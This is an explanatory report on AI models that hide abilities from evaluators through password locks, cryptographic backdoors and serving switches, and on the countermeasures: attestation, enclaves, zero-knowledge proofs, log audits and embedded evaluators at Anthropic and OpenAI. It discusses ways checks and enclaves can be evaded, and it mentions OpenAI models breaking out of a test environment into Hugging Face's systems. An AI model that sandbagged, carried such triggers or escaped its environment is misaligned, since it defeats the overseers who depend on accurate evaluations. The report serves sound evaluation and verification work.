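An evaluator with access to the weights could search for the signature check and might then edit the model so that the check always passes, much as researchers unlocked password-locked models by changing their internal activity. Eggen and colleagues describe a 2024 construction by Draguns and others that builds cryptographic functions into the weights of a language model. Even with the weights, no efficient search can find an input that triggers this backdoor. The construction is not fully white-box undetectable, however, so an evaluator might still find signs that the backdoor exists.

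The white-box theorems for networks without obfuscation show how to hide a way to manipulate a network's outputs. They do not show how to hide a complex skill such as hacking, which would also have to be somewhere in the weights. Evaluators could still miss such a skill. The testers in the proofs know the honest training procedure and can generate honest models for comparison, but an evaluator of a leading commercial model usually has neither the procedure nor the comparison models.

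### Remedies that need no detection

Even if nobody can detect a backdoor, it may be possible to prevent it or make it harmless. Goldwasser and colleagues considered three ways to do so.

The first defense is to control the randomness used in training. The cosine backdoor and the one by Bogdanov and colleagues both depend on the trainer choosing the random numbers. A client could supply those numbers instead, or several servers could generate them jointly, which keeps them random as long as one server is honest. The trainer would also have to prove that it used these numbers and followed the procedure, and Goldwasser and colleagues expect such a proof to take considerably more work than the training itself. They acknowledge that this defense helps mainly when the client specifies the procedure and buys only computing power. An AI developer designs its own procedure, so it could train a password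 lock into the model even with properly generated random numbers.

Further training might also remove a backdoor, but Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a trainer can make any network immune to it. In their proof, the trainer combines three copies of the network by majority vote. A small change to any single weight affects at most one vote, so the output stays the same. Gradient descent, the standard training method, adjusts each weight according to how a small change in it would affect the output. Since no such change has any effect here, the weights stay as they are. However, an evaluator would probably notice that the model wasn't learning anything.

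The signature backdoor can resist further training less conspicuously. Ordinary inputs never pass the signature check, so training on them typically leaves that part of the network unchanged while the rest learns normally. Fine-tuning unlocked the password-locked models after a few examples, but those locks had no such protection, so that result may not carry over. However, the proof shows only that the check survives, and fine-tuning might still bring out a skill stored elsewhere in the model.

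The third remedy adds random noise to the input many times and averages the model's outputs. If h is the original model, h̃ is the averaged one and σ is the amount of noise, then for any two inputs x and y:

|h̃(x) − h̃(y)| ≤ (e√2 / σ) × ‖x − y‖

Here e is about 2.718 and ‖x − y‖ is the distance between the inputs. A small alteration can no longer change the output much, and more noise protects against larger alterations. But noise can also raise the model's average error, by up to 2Lσ√d under the theorem's assumptions, where d is the number of input values and L measures how sharply the correct answer can change. A trainer who knows σ can design a backdoor that uses larger alterations.

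*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) points out another problem with noise. A dishonest trainer can corrupt the model's answers on every input near a chosen target, so averaging over those answers still gives a wrong result. The paper's method queries the model at points that may be far from the target.

A user can sometimes correct a program's errors without finding out which inputs it gets wrong. Suppose a program P adds and subtracts whole numbers, wrapping around at a fixed limit, and gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To add x and y, the user picks a random number u and asks P for three results: x + u, y − u, and the sum of those two. The u cancels out, leaving x + y. If the errors are independent, all three answers are right about 61% of the time (0.85³). The user repeats this with new values of u and takes the most common answer, which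 is almost certainly correct.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues proved that similar methods work for some machine learning models. The model must be accurate on average, which the user can check with a modest number of samples, and the correct answers must follow a fairly simple pattern, such as one close to a linear or polynomial function. In the linear case, the method picks two random points on a line through the input of interest, queries the model at both, and estimates the answer by linear extrapolation. It repeats this and takes the median. The number of queries doesn't grow with the number of input values, n, whereas training a new model would take at least on the order of n examples.

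However, the basic linear method magnifies errors. It guarantees an answer within a tolerance δ only if the model's error on most inputs is below δ/(20n), where n is the number of input values. With 1,000 input values, that error must be less than 1/20,000 of the tolerance. A second version tolerates larger errors if the noise in the correct answers is not malicious. Writing software or finding security flaws follows no known pattern of this kind, so neither version applies to a large language model.

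Even a cleaning method that worked on language models would not let an evaluator measure an ability hidden behind a key, because removing the device would leave the weak model that the evaluator had already tested. Cleaning would help if the developer had to release only the cleaned model, since the low score would then be accurate for everyone who used it. But the developer would still have the original, and outsiders would need proof that its servers were running the cleaned version.

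## Proving that the tested model is the deployed model

Swapping one model for another takes little skill, but technology can make it much harder. If a developer has to prove which model is running, first for evaluators and later for customers, it cannot give a weak model to one group and a strong one to the other.

### Committing to a model

The developer starts by publishing a commitment, usually a cryptographic hash of the weights. A hash is a short number computed from a file. Changing a single weight produces a different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same one. The developer can publish the hash without revealing the weights, because nobody can reconstruct the file from it.

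A commitment to the weights alone would miss a switch in the serving system. The developer must therefore also commit to the serving software, including the standing instructions, the safety filters and any other model that can answer in place of the main one.

A commitment also helps with later investigations. A court or regulator that obtains a set of weights can hash them and confirm that they are the ones evaluators tested. But a hash cannot restore deleted weights, so someone has to keep a copy.

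### An attested evaluation, step by step

A hash identifies a file but does not show that a computer is running it. Attestation can show this by using a secure enclave. This is a protected environment whose memory the hardware encrypts so that even the computer's owner cannot read it. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, and the chip uses them to derive a private key for signing statements. The manufacturer also publishes certificates that let anyone check those signatures.

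Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, and Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, describe similar procedures. Combined with a commitment made in advance, an attested evaluation would work like this:

1. The developer publishes hashes of the weights and serving software. The evaluator can publish a hash of the tests, so that neither side can change its part later.
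2. An enclave starts up. Each layer of software hashes the next one before handing over control, from the firmware up to the program that runs the model.
3. The enclave creates a new pair of encryption keys. The chip signs a report containing the software hashes, the enclave's public key and a random number that the evaluator has just supplied. The random number stops the developer from reusing an old report.
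4. The evaluator checks the signature and compares the hashes with the expected values. If the source code is public and always compiles to exactly the same file, the evaluator can compile it independently to find out what those values should be.
5. The developer and the evaluator send the weights and the tests to the enclave in encrypted form. The enclave hashes the weights, compares the result with the commitment and runs the tests.
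6. The enclave releases the result with a signed statement.

If H is the hash function, M the model, T the tests, S the enclave's software and R the result, the chip signs:

(H(M), H(T), H(S), R)

Anyone can check this statement without seeing the model or the tests. The tests reach the enclave encrypted, so software outside it cannot read or alter them.

Encryption does not stop a program inside the enclave from leaking what it reads, so each side needs to know what the other's code does. This is difficult when the code is a trade secret. Trask and colleagues propose letting each side hide parts of its code, provided the hidden parts call only functions on an approved list. The list could include a function that adds two tables of numbers, but not one that sends data over a network.

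### The August 2026 pilot

Google announced the first use of this approach on a company's private model in August 2026, in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026). The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, and then Singapore's AI Safety Institute tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller models. Neither evaluator could see the weights. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google could not see the prompts or the model's answers. OpenMined is a nonprofit whose software, PySyft, managed how the two sides submitted and approved code.

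AVERI used prompts from a reserve set of AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the consortium MLCommons. No model had ever processed these prompts, which covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. AVERI's staff decrypted and judged the answers. Singapore's institute used its own prompts, designed to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore. Both tests therefore measured how willing the model was to produce harmful content rather than how capable it was.

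The pilot ran on a single NVIDIA H100, an AI processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead at less than 5%, citing NVIDIA's 2023 measurements. Their technical report does not give the price, the number of prompts or the scores. They consider legal agreements and code review a bigger obstacle than computing overhead.

A 2024 trial had already pointed to this problem. Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, worked with OpenMined to test GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, on five rows of a public biology dataset. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that agreeing on the evaluation and running it took 28 minutes, even with everyone on the same call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the results took 71 seconds of that.

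The 2026 pilot protected real secrets, but its guarantees were weaker than those of the full design. Google would have needed a large engineering effort to run Gemini using only public software components, so neither AVERI's inspection nor the approved-list check could cover all the code. AVERI knew this and accepted the arrangement. Outsiders also could not reproduce the enclave's operating system files, because building them requires Google's private signing keys. Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report.

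### What "double-blind" leaves out

In a double-blind drug trial, neither the patients nor the doctors treating them know who is getting the drug. In Google's pilot, each side was blind only to the other's material. Google knew that an evaluation was taking place, who was running it and which model it had supplied, which is all a developer needs to know to substitute a weaker model. The term "double-blind" is misleading in that respect. A disguised test is closer to a blind trial because the developer doesn't know it is happening.

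Isaac and colleagues present the pilot mainly as a defence against contamination, which inflates scores. Keeping the prompts secret would also stop a developer from training a model to fail them specifically, but the model could still recognise the general style of a safety test. Secret prompts also don't show that the weights in the enclave are the ones Google serves to customers, and the technical report describes no step that links the two.

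### Linking an audit to later answers

Schnabl and colleagues designed their protocol to link the audited model to the deployed one. After the audit, the enclave publishes the signed result in a public log. When a customer later uses the model, a second enclave retrieves the result and hashes the weights it has loaded. If the hashes don't match, the enclave stops. If they do, it issues a signed statement with each answer, linking the model, the prompt, the answer and the audit result. The customer can use the statement to check that the answer came from the audited weights, and can show it to a regulator if the answer reveals something the audit missed.

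The prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, in Amazon enclaves. These enclaves could not use a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that normally runs language models. To save memory, the prototype compressed each of the model's weights to 4 bits.

| Set-up | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Enclave without a GPU | $5.80 | 1.84 |
| Same number of processor cores, no enclave | $2.61 | 2.04 |
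| GPU, no enclave | $0.12 | 202 |

The enclave cost 2.2 times as much as an ordinary server without a GPU, and about 48 times as much as a GPU. The paper's summary gives 21.7 times for the second comparison, but that is the ratio between an ordinary server and a GPU. Most of the extra cost came from not using a GPU, and newer enclaves can use one. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) reports that running a model in a GPU enclave adds about 5% to 7% to the cost. McCann-Sayles and Verma work for Tinfoil, which sells enclave hosting.

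The protocol also lets a developer audit a compressed model and deploy the full one, with a signed statement that the compressed model was made from the full one. This could hide a dangerous ability without a defeat device, because compression can make a model less capable. On the multiple-choice test MMLU, the compressed model in the enclave scored 51.4% and the uncompressed one on the GPU scored 58.9%, although the two also differed in how much text they could take in at once. An evaluator testing for dangerous skills should therefore insist on testing the full model.

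Companies are already building commercial services on enclaves, mainly to protect customers' data. Google Cloud is working with Apple to run Apple's Private Cloud Compute on enclaves with Intel processors and NVIDIA GPUs. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* sets out design principles for serving models this way to protect both the customer's data and the model. If customers already receive answers from an enclave, showing them which weights produced those answers takes relatively little extra work.

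### Zero-knowledge proofs of inference

An evaluator who does not trust the hardware can ask for a mathematical proof instead. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the secret information behind it. In this case, the developer runs the model and proves that the weights matching a published commitment produce a given answer to a given prompt. The evaluator then checks the proof against the commitment. Constructing a convincing proof of a false statement would take an infeasible amount of computation.

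These proofs were once practical only for tiny models, and they are still slow on ordinary processors. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports that proving a 16-token calculation on 32 processor threads took 104 seconds for the smallest version of GPT-2 and 526 seconds for a larger one. GPUs are much faster. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that a system called zkLLM took 388 seconds to produce a proof for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. The 183-kilobyte proof took 2.4 seconds to check.

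Newer systems are faster still. *Sable* (2026) compares them by proving time per parameter and token, in picoseconds (trillionths of a second). zkLLM took 30.2 picoseconds on a 13-billion-parameter model, while Sable took 0.48 to 0.75 on a 32-billion-parameter model. Part of the improvement came from a faster GPU. Sable's proofs are also not yet zero-knowledge, so they do not guarantee that the weights stay secret. FlashProve's proofs are zero-knowledge, and it took 0.56 picoseconds per parameter in use on a much larger "mixture of experts", a model that uses only some of its weights for each token.

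At Sable's speed, proving takes roughly 15 to 24 milliseconds per token for a 32-billion-parameter model. Proving every token of a test as long as the AI Security Institute's 100-million-token hacking test would take one GPU about 18 to 28 days, or longer if the prompts were very long. A developer could divide the work among many GPUs, so the expense would be manageable for an important test. Proving every answer given to customers would cost far more.

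Proving only parts of the calculation takes less computation than proving all of it. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, the provider commits to every intermediate value the model computed, then reveals the values and weights along a sampled path through the network. Committing took 5.8 milliseconds and checking took about 12, though each proof was about 3.4 megabytes. A sampled path can miss an error elsewhere in the network, but running an entirely different model would change values almost everywhere, so a small sample should expose the substitution.

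### Checking a sample of requests after release

Outsiders can catch a developer that regularly substitutes another model by checking a random sample of answers. The developer could log each request with its answer, the hash of the model version and any random choices the software made, and publish a commitment to the log at regular intervals. An auditor would wait until the commitment was published, then choose entries at random and rerun those requests on the committed weights.

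If 1% of requests went to another model, 300 random checks would have a 95% chance of including at least one substituted request. The number of checks needed depends on the share of substituted requests rather than the size of the log, so 300 would be enough even for a service that answers a billion requests. If the developer had tested a weak model and sold a strong one to everyone, a few checks would reveal it.

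Auditors can do better still by concentrating on the requests that matter. If a hidden model answered 1% of all requests but 20% of those about hacking, 14 random checks of hacking requests would give the same 95% chance of catching it as 300 random checks of the whole log.

An honest developer's answers will not always match exactly, because small rounding differences between machines can change a word and everything after it. The auditor can allow for this by comparing the model's internal activity as well as its text. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* describes TOPLOC, a method in which the provider stores compact fingerprints of that activity that let an auditor later detect a change of model, prompt or numerical precision. TOPLOC needs the provider's cooperation, whereas an outsider can run statistical identity tests on returned text alone.

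Overhead varies widely between methods. *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (2026) describes a method in which the provider commits to a record of features in the model's internal activity, which takes less than a millisecond and needs no enclave. The paper compares this with AFTUNE, which records parts of the calculation and rechecks some of them inside an enclave, adding 14% to 83% overhead.

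Log checks would also expose private conversations to the auditor unless the repeated runs took place inside an enclave that reported only whether the answers matched.

A bigger weakness is that the developer writes the log. Customers could receive signed receipts and check that their own requests appear in the log, which would make it risky to leave out ordinary traffic. But a favoured client or employee who knowingly used a stronger model would have no reason to complain about a missing entry. These checks can show that the public gets the tested model, but can't rule out that the developer has another one.

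Developers also update their models, and each new version needs a new commitment. The log would record when the change happened, but someone would still have to decide whether the old test results applied to the new version.

### Devices that pass these checks

If a defeat device is in the weights, the model will pass every check described so far, because the same weights run in the test and in deployment. Volkswagen's test cars and customers' cars likewise carried the same software, so comparing hashes would not have revealed the device.

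A switch in the serving software can also go undetected if the developer includes it in the commitment. The evaluator then knows that customers use the same program, but has to read the code to find out whether the program treats tests differently from ordinary use. The 2026 pilot left parts of Google's code uninspected, and those parts could have contained such a switch, though nothing suggests that Google put one there.

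Logs may still help against a key-unlocked defeat device, because any logged request that used the key would contain it. Rerunning that request would give the same answer, so the check would find no mismatch. But an auditor who noticed an unusually capable answer could remove odd pieces of text from the prompt and see whether the model performed worse. This would work only if someone had used the key on a logged service and the auditor had sampled that request.

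Cryptography can also be used to prove some facts about the weights themselves. *ServeGuard* (Dahlem and Vieira, 2026) does this for adapters to public models. Safety monitors often cover only part of a model's internal activity, so a publisher could hide an adapter's trigger in the rest. To rule this out, the publisher builds the adapter so that it can read only the activity that a named public monitor covers. The publisher then proves this in zero knowledge, which takes 6 to 48 seconds.

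Dahlem and Vieira's proof rules out one kind of hidden channel in an adapter for a public model. It would not rule out a password lock whose trigger is visible to the monitor, and it does not apply to most leading commercial models, because they are not public. The proof also does not cover what a server loads, so it would have to be combined with attestation. Verified randomness in training could block some cryptographic backdoors, but not a lock that the developer builds into the model through its training data.

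### Inspecting a sealed model

Sealing the weights in an enclave protects the developer's secrets, but it can also keep evaluators from using the methods most likely to find a defeat device. An evaluator who can only send prompts to the enclave knows which model is running but otherwise has no better access to it than an ordinary user.

The analysis can run inside the enclave instead. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes an interface that would let evaluators study a model's internal signals without receiving the weights, and would limit how much information leaves the enclave. Without such limits, an evaluator might be able to export enough measurements to reconstruct parts of the model. The proposal describes the hardware as ready for production, but the evaluation software still has to be built and tested.

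Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, has tried part of this on Tinfoil's platform. It ran GLM-5.1, an open model with about 744 billion parameters, on eight GPUs in an enclave, and used a tool from Britain's AI Security Institute to record the model's internal activity. McCann-Sayles and Verma report that the enclave added 33% to 38% to the running time. GLM-5.1 is far larger than the model in Google's pilot, so size alone no longer rules out enclaves, though its weights were already public.

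The enclave accounted for only part of the slowdown. GPUs normally replay a recorded sequence of instructions for each token, but the inspection tool has to interrupt the model at every layer, so the CPU sends each instruction separately. In an enclave, the CPU and GPU encrypt everything they send each other, which slows these extra messages. In one comparison, a task that normally took 0.445 seconds took 1.567 seconds with the tool and 2.168 seconds with both the tool and the enclave, nearly five times as long. McCann-Sayles and Verma think that a tool designed for enclaves could avoid some of the slowdown by interrupting only the layers under study.

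Recording activity is less useful than retraining, which has been the most reliable way to recover hidden abilities in research models. Schnabl and colleagues say their protocol's preparation stage could include fine-tuning. An evaluator could then train the sealed model on a few correct examples and receive only the new score and a signed statement that training started from the committed weights.

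### Hardware attacks and control of the hardware

Attestation requires the evaluator to trust the chip and its manufacturer. Anyone who extracted a chip's signing key could sign a false report, such as one stating that an enclave was running the tested model when it was running another. The manufacturer could do the same by misusing the keys behind its certificates.

Researchers have found several ways to attack enclaves. Side-channel attacks infer secrets from indirect signs, such as how long an operation takes. Fault injection disturbs the chip, for example by changing its voltage, to make it produce errors. Memory aliasing makes two addresses refer to the same piece of memory, which can let an attacker reach memory that the chip is supposed to protect. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues argue that past flaws helped manufacturers improve enclaves, but warn that clusters of GPUs could leak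 information through the timing of messages between them.

Manufacturers fix some flaws with new firmware. The signed report identifies the firmware version, so an evaluator can refuse to use a machine that lacks a known fix. This check doesn't protect against a flaw that only the attacker knows about. Evaluators usually cannot inspect the lowest layers of firmware, because manufacturers keep that code secret. Trask and colleagues point out that this firmware is the same for every user of the hardware, which makes it hard for an operator to tamper with it for one victim.

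Enclaves were designed mainly to protect customers from a cloud company that might spy on them. In an AI evaluation, the developer itself might be the attacker, and it might own the data centre and have months of physical access to the machines. Trask and colleagues say that the guarantees hold unless the cloud provider and the hardware manufacturer collude. Google was both the developer and the cloud provider in the 2026 pilot, although Intel and NVIDIA made the main chips. A developer that ran its models on chips it designed could be the cloud provider and the hardware manufacturer as well, and its attestation would then provide little more assurance than its own word.

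An evaluator can reduce this risk by using machines that a neutral organisation hosts and guards. The evaluator can also repeat the evaluation on hardware from different manufacturers, so that a forger would have to break each manufacturer's hardware. Schnabl and colleagues warn that this second approach makes the weights and the tests less secure, because a flaw in any one enclave could leak them.

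### Which checks find which devices

| Device | Attested test alone | Attested deployment or log checks | Disguised tests | Inspection or training inside the enclave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A different model for customers | No | Yes, for traffic that the checks cover | Yes, if the disguise works | No, the evaluator has only the weak model |
| Switch in software outside the enclave | It cannot alter encrypted tests | Yes, if the record shows what the user originally sent | Yes, if the disguise works | No, the switch is not in the weights |
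| Switch in the committed serving software | Only if someone can read the code | No, the software is the same | Yes, if the disguise works | Possibly, if the evaluator can run the weights without that software |
| Test-triggered device in the weights | No | No | Yes, if the disguise works | Often, if the evaluator has correct examples for training |
| Key-unlocked device in the weights | No | Only if the auditor finds a request containing the key | No | Often for simple password locks; uncertain for cryptographic ones |

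## Evaluators' access and independence

Even if attestation shows that customers get the tested model, that model may contain a defeat device, or the company may have a stronger model elsewhere. Evidence on both points may exist outside the model, since building a defeat device leaves traces in the company's records and its staff's memories.

### What a dishonest developer would have to falsify

To put a password lock in a model's weights, staff have to prepare a special set of training examples. Developers normally log each training run, including its data and settings. A developer hiding a lock would have to delete or relabel both the examples and the run, and make sure the remaining logs still accounted for the final weights. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a further check called compute accounting, in which auditors track how a company uses its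 computing power and look for undeclared training. This works better for large runs than for small ones, and the short round of fine-tuning that can add a password lock would add very little to a large company's total.

A switch in the serving system would be in the code instead. Companies keep their source code under version control, which records who made each change and when. In Git, the most common system, each version's identifier is a hash that depends on the history before it. Removing an old change would therefore alter every later identifier, and the history would no longer match engineers' copies of the code. A careful developer would keep the switch out of the main code, but would then have to show the evaluator a different program from the one on its servers. Attestation of the serving software could expose the difference.

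A company that hides a model's skill from evaluators will usually want to know how strong that skill is, so it has probably tested the full model itself. To conceal those results, it would have to falsify the scores its own researchers use or keep a second set that few people can see. A higher internal score may reflect the staff's better tools rather than deceit, so the evaluator can ask them to repeat their test, under observation, on the exact weights the evaluator received. If the staff get 60% where the evaluator got 5%, the two sides can swap prompts, tools and settings one at a time until they find the cause.

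Checkpoints can show when a low score first appeared. If a model's hacking score rises for months and then collapses in the last week of training while its coding score holds steady, the evaluator knows which stage to examine. The cause may be innocent, such as refusal training, so the evaluator should compare helpful-only versions. To conceal a lock added late, the developer would have to doctor the earlier checkpoints too, or say it had deleted them. Doctoring them is harder if the developer published a hash of each one during training. A lock built in from the start of training might never produce a drop.

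Interviews can reveal facts that nobody wrote down. An evaluator can ask an engineer, a product manager and a safety researcher separately about the same decision, then compare their answers with messages from the time. To hide a defeat device, the company would need everyone who knew about it to tell the same false story, and would have to alter the messages to match. But if only five people knew, the evaluator could interview fifty others who all answered truthfully and still not learn about the device. The five may also fear for their jobs, and how safely they can speak depends partly on whistleblower law.

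### Four levels of assurance

Auditors rarely get all of this evidence. Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) by how much auditors see and how much they take on trust. The cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Length and rough cost | What auditors get | What could still escape them |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Black-box access to several versions of a model, and a few internal documents | Any intentional concealment |
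| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Grey-box access, samples of training logs, records of computing power, interviews | Sophisticated fraud and undisclosed training runs |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | White-box access to all models, training data, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
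| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | All of the above, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and short-notice inspections | Evasion methods that nobody foresaw |

Only AAL-4 is meant to be reliable even when a well-resourced developer is determined to lie. Brundage and colleagues modelled it partly on arms control, where each side expects the other to cheat. Several independently chosen teams would audit the company at once. They would take apart samples of its hardware to look for tampering, and whistleblowers would earn a bounty for revealing undeclared computing power.

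In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged that AAL-4 was not yet feasible but might be ready in late 2027 if serious investment began soon. They described AAL-1 as the peak of current practice and recommended AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. At both levels, auditors assume that the company is not actively deceiving them. An AAL-2 audit could still catch a crude device, because they would look for sandbagging and compare the statistical signatures of the audited and deployed models. A password lock might survive even AAL-3. Brundage and colleagues' example of an AAL-3 finding rules out only undisclosed training runs above an agreed size.

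The paper also warns of "portfolio blindness", in which auditors assess a company's best-known product correctly but miss a riskier model elsewhere in the company. Many of the paper's contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI, and Brundage heads AVERI, so they have some interest in demand for audits. The paper nevertheless openly acknowledges that the cheaper kinds of audit can detect little.

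### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing "employee-like access". The team would check whether Anthropic kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess training as well as finished models. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman then made a similar commitment, and that Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support.

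Two earlier pilots had been much smaller. In March, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. The investigators could not query the model involved or get direct access to the relevant infrastructure data. They also had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

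Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues from the Hugging Face incident that testing only the final checkpoint is too late. The incident happened during development, so no test just before release could have caught it. Some of the worst harm could come from models that a company uses internally long before it sells them, and much of the risk depends on the company's procedures and controls. Apollo, which was preparing to become an embedded evaluator itself, is mainly concerned with models that deceive their developers. Timing matters just as much when the developer deceives evaluators, because an evaluator who has measured a model throughout training has an independent record of its scores that the company cannot rewrite.

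Anthropic acted first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that METR staff had begun to receive employee-like access. Six staff members received it and worked in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic also named the nonprofit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators.

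OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators but argued that the arrangement fell short of Altman's pledge, because the evaluators would get only "some of the same internal resources" as OpenAI's researchers, depending on the task. Apollo and METR are to look for misbehaviour by OpenAI's models. Neither has the job of checking whether OpenAI is honest with evaluators, though either might find a defeat device in the checkpoints and training records it sees.

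### Access is not evidence

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) examines how to ensure that outsiders' access to AI companies produces useful results. An evaluator with a desk and a login at a company may still see only what its staff think to show. When METR moved into Anthropic's offices, Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access.

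Evaluators also need specific claims to test. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature because companies make few structured safety claims that anyone could confirm or refute. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes building assessments around such claims. To address defeat devices, a company could state that it never trained the model to do worse on hacking tasks and that it has disclosed the best score it obtained on a named test. An evaluator could disprove the first claim by finding such a training run, and the second by finding a higher score the company had obtained.

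### What METR could check at Anthropic

METR's reviews of Anthropic in late 2026 give some idea of how useful different kinds of access are. In August, Anthropic published a risk report arguing, among other things, that its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, using the internal version of the report, which included material Anthropic had withheld from the public.

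The evaluators' best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples in the withheld material, which readers of the public version could not see, led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

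Jurkovic and colleagues worked from the internal report alone, before METR had employee-like access. They could judge whether Anthropic's conclusions followed from its evidence, but not whether the evidence was true. The table of contents of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists a claim that the risk from "deliberately engineered misalignment" is low. If a company were dishonest, a reviewer would have to search the training records to test such a claim, because a false statement in the internal report would mislead the reviewer as well as the public.

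METR saw much more for two documents it published in November. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on the private report and extensive other internal data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold. The companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers. METR was free to describe in general terms what it had left out and which findings depended on it.

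Apollo defends this kind of arrangement, arguing that an independent reviewer who examines sensitive records and reports only the conclusion can make a developer's claims more credible without exposing its secrets. Cotra objects that nobody can develop safety standards from judgements whose basis is hidden. If METR reported that it had found no defeat device, readers who could not see the evidence would have to trust METR's competence and independence.

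### The developers' case for limits

Anyone who stole a model's weights could run it without its safeguards, so developers are right to worry about how well evaluators protect what they receive. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's public-facing systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

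Trade secrets are harder to protect when evaluators work on site, because evaluators may see plans unrelated to their task. An evaluator with several clients could also unintentionally carry ideas from one to another. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, add that evaluators have their own secrets to protect, such as test questions the developer must not see.

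These concerns justify restricting what evaluators take away more than what they see. Charnock, Williams and colleagues suggest vetting evaluators, supervising their work, keeping them away from unrelated projects and making them wait before they join a competitor. Companies planning a merger already let small "clean teams" read each other's confidential files. However, supervision lets the company learn what the evaluator is testing. Brundage and colleagues recommend test environments where the company cannot watch or influence the tests.

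Charnock, Williams and colleagues also mention the worry that evaluators might uncover improprieties and expose a company to legal trouble. From the public's point of view, that possibility is a reason to give evaluators access.

Cost is a weaker objection for the largest companies. Brundage and colleagues estimate that the deepest audits cost several million dollars a year, while Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, an average of at least $200 million a year each. Engineers' time to answer evaluators' questions may be scarcer than money.

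### Who pays, who can end access and who approves publication

METR, which takes no money from frontier labs, raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. Accenture, by contrast, is investing alongside the company it evaluates. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should not hold shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally, but Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation.

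An evaluator with independent funding still needs the developer's permission for access. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not, because Anthropic can revoke its access at any time and METR has too few staff for the job. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but bank supervisors have legal powers that a bank cannot withdraw.

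Gyges wrote in September, before METR's reviews appeared. In those reviews, METR criticised Anthropic's evidence and disagreed with the company about the threshold, which counts against the idea that METR says whatever suits the company. METR (2026) had also found in May that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. But Anthropic had chosen to show its evidence in these cases, so they reveal little about what would happen if METR found something the company wanted to hide.

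Control over publication would matter most in that case. Anthropic could veto the whole October review, though it removed nothing. In November it could redact non-public information, and METR could say that it had. Under Apollo's agreement, OpenAI may request redactions of confidential material, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer told Apollo about a defeat device, but OpenAI would not confirm it and Apollo found no other proof, Apollo could report only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something and how that limited its conclusions.

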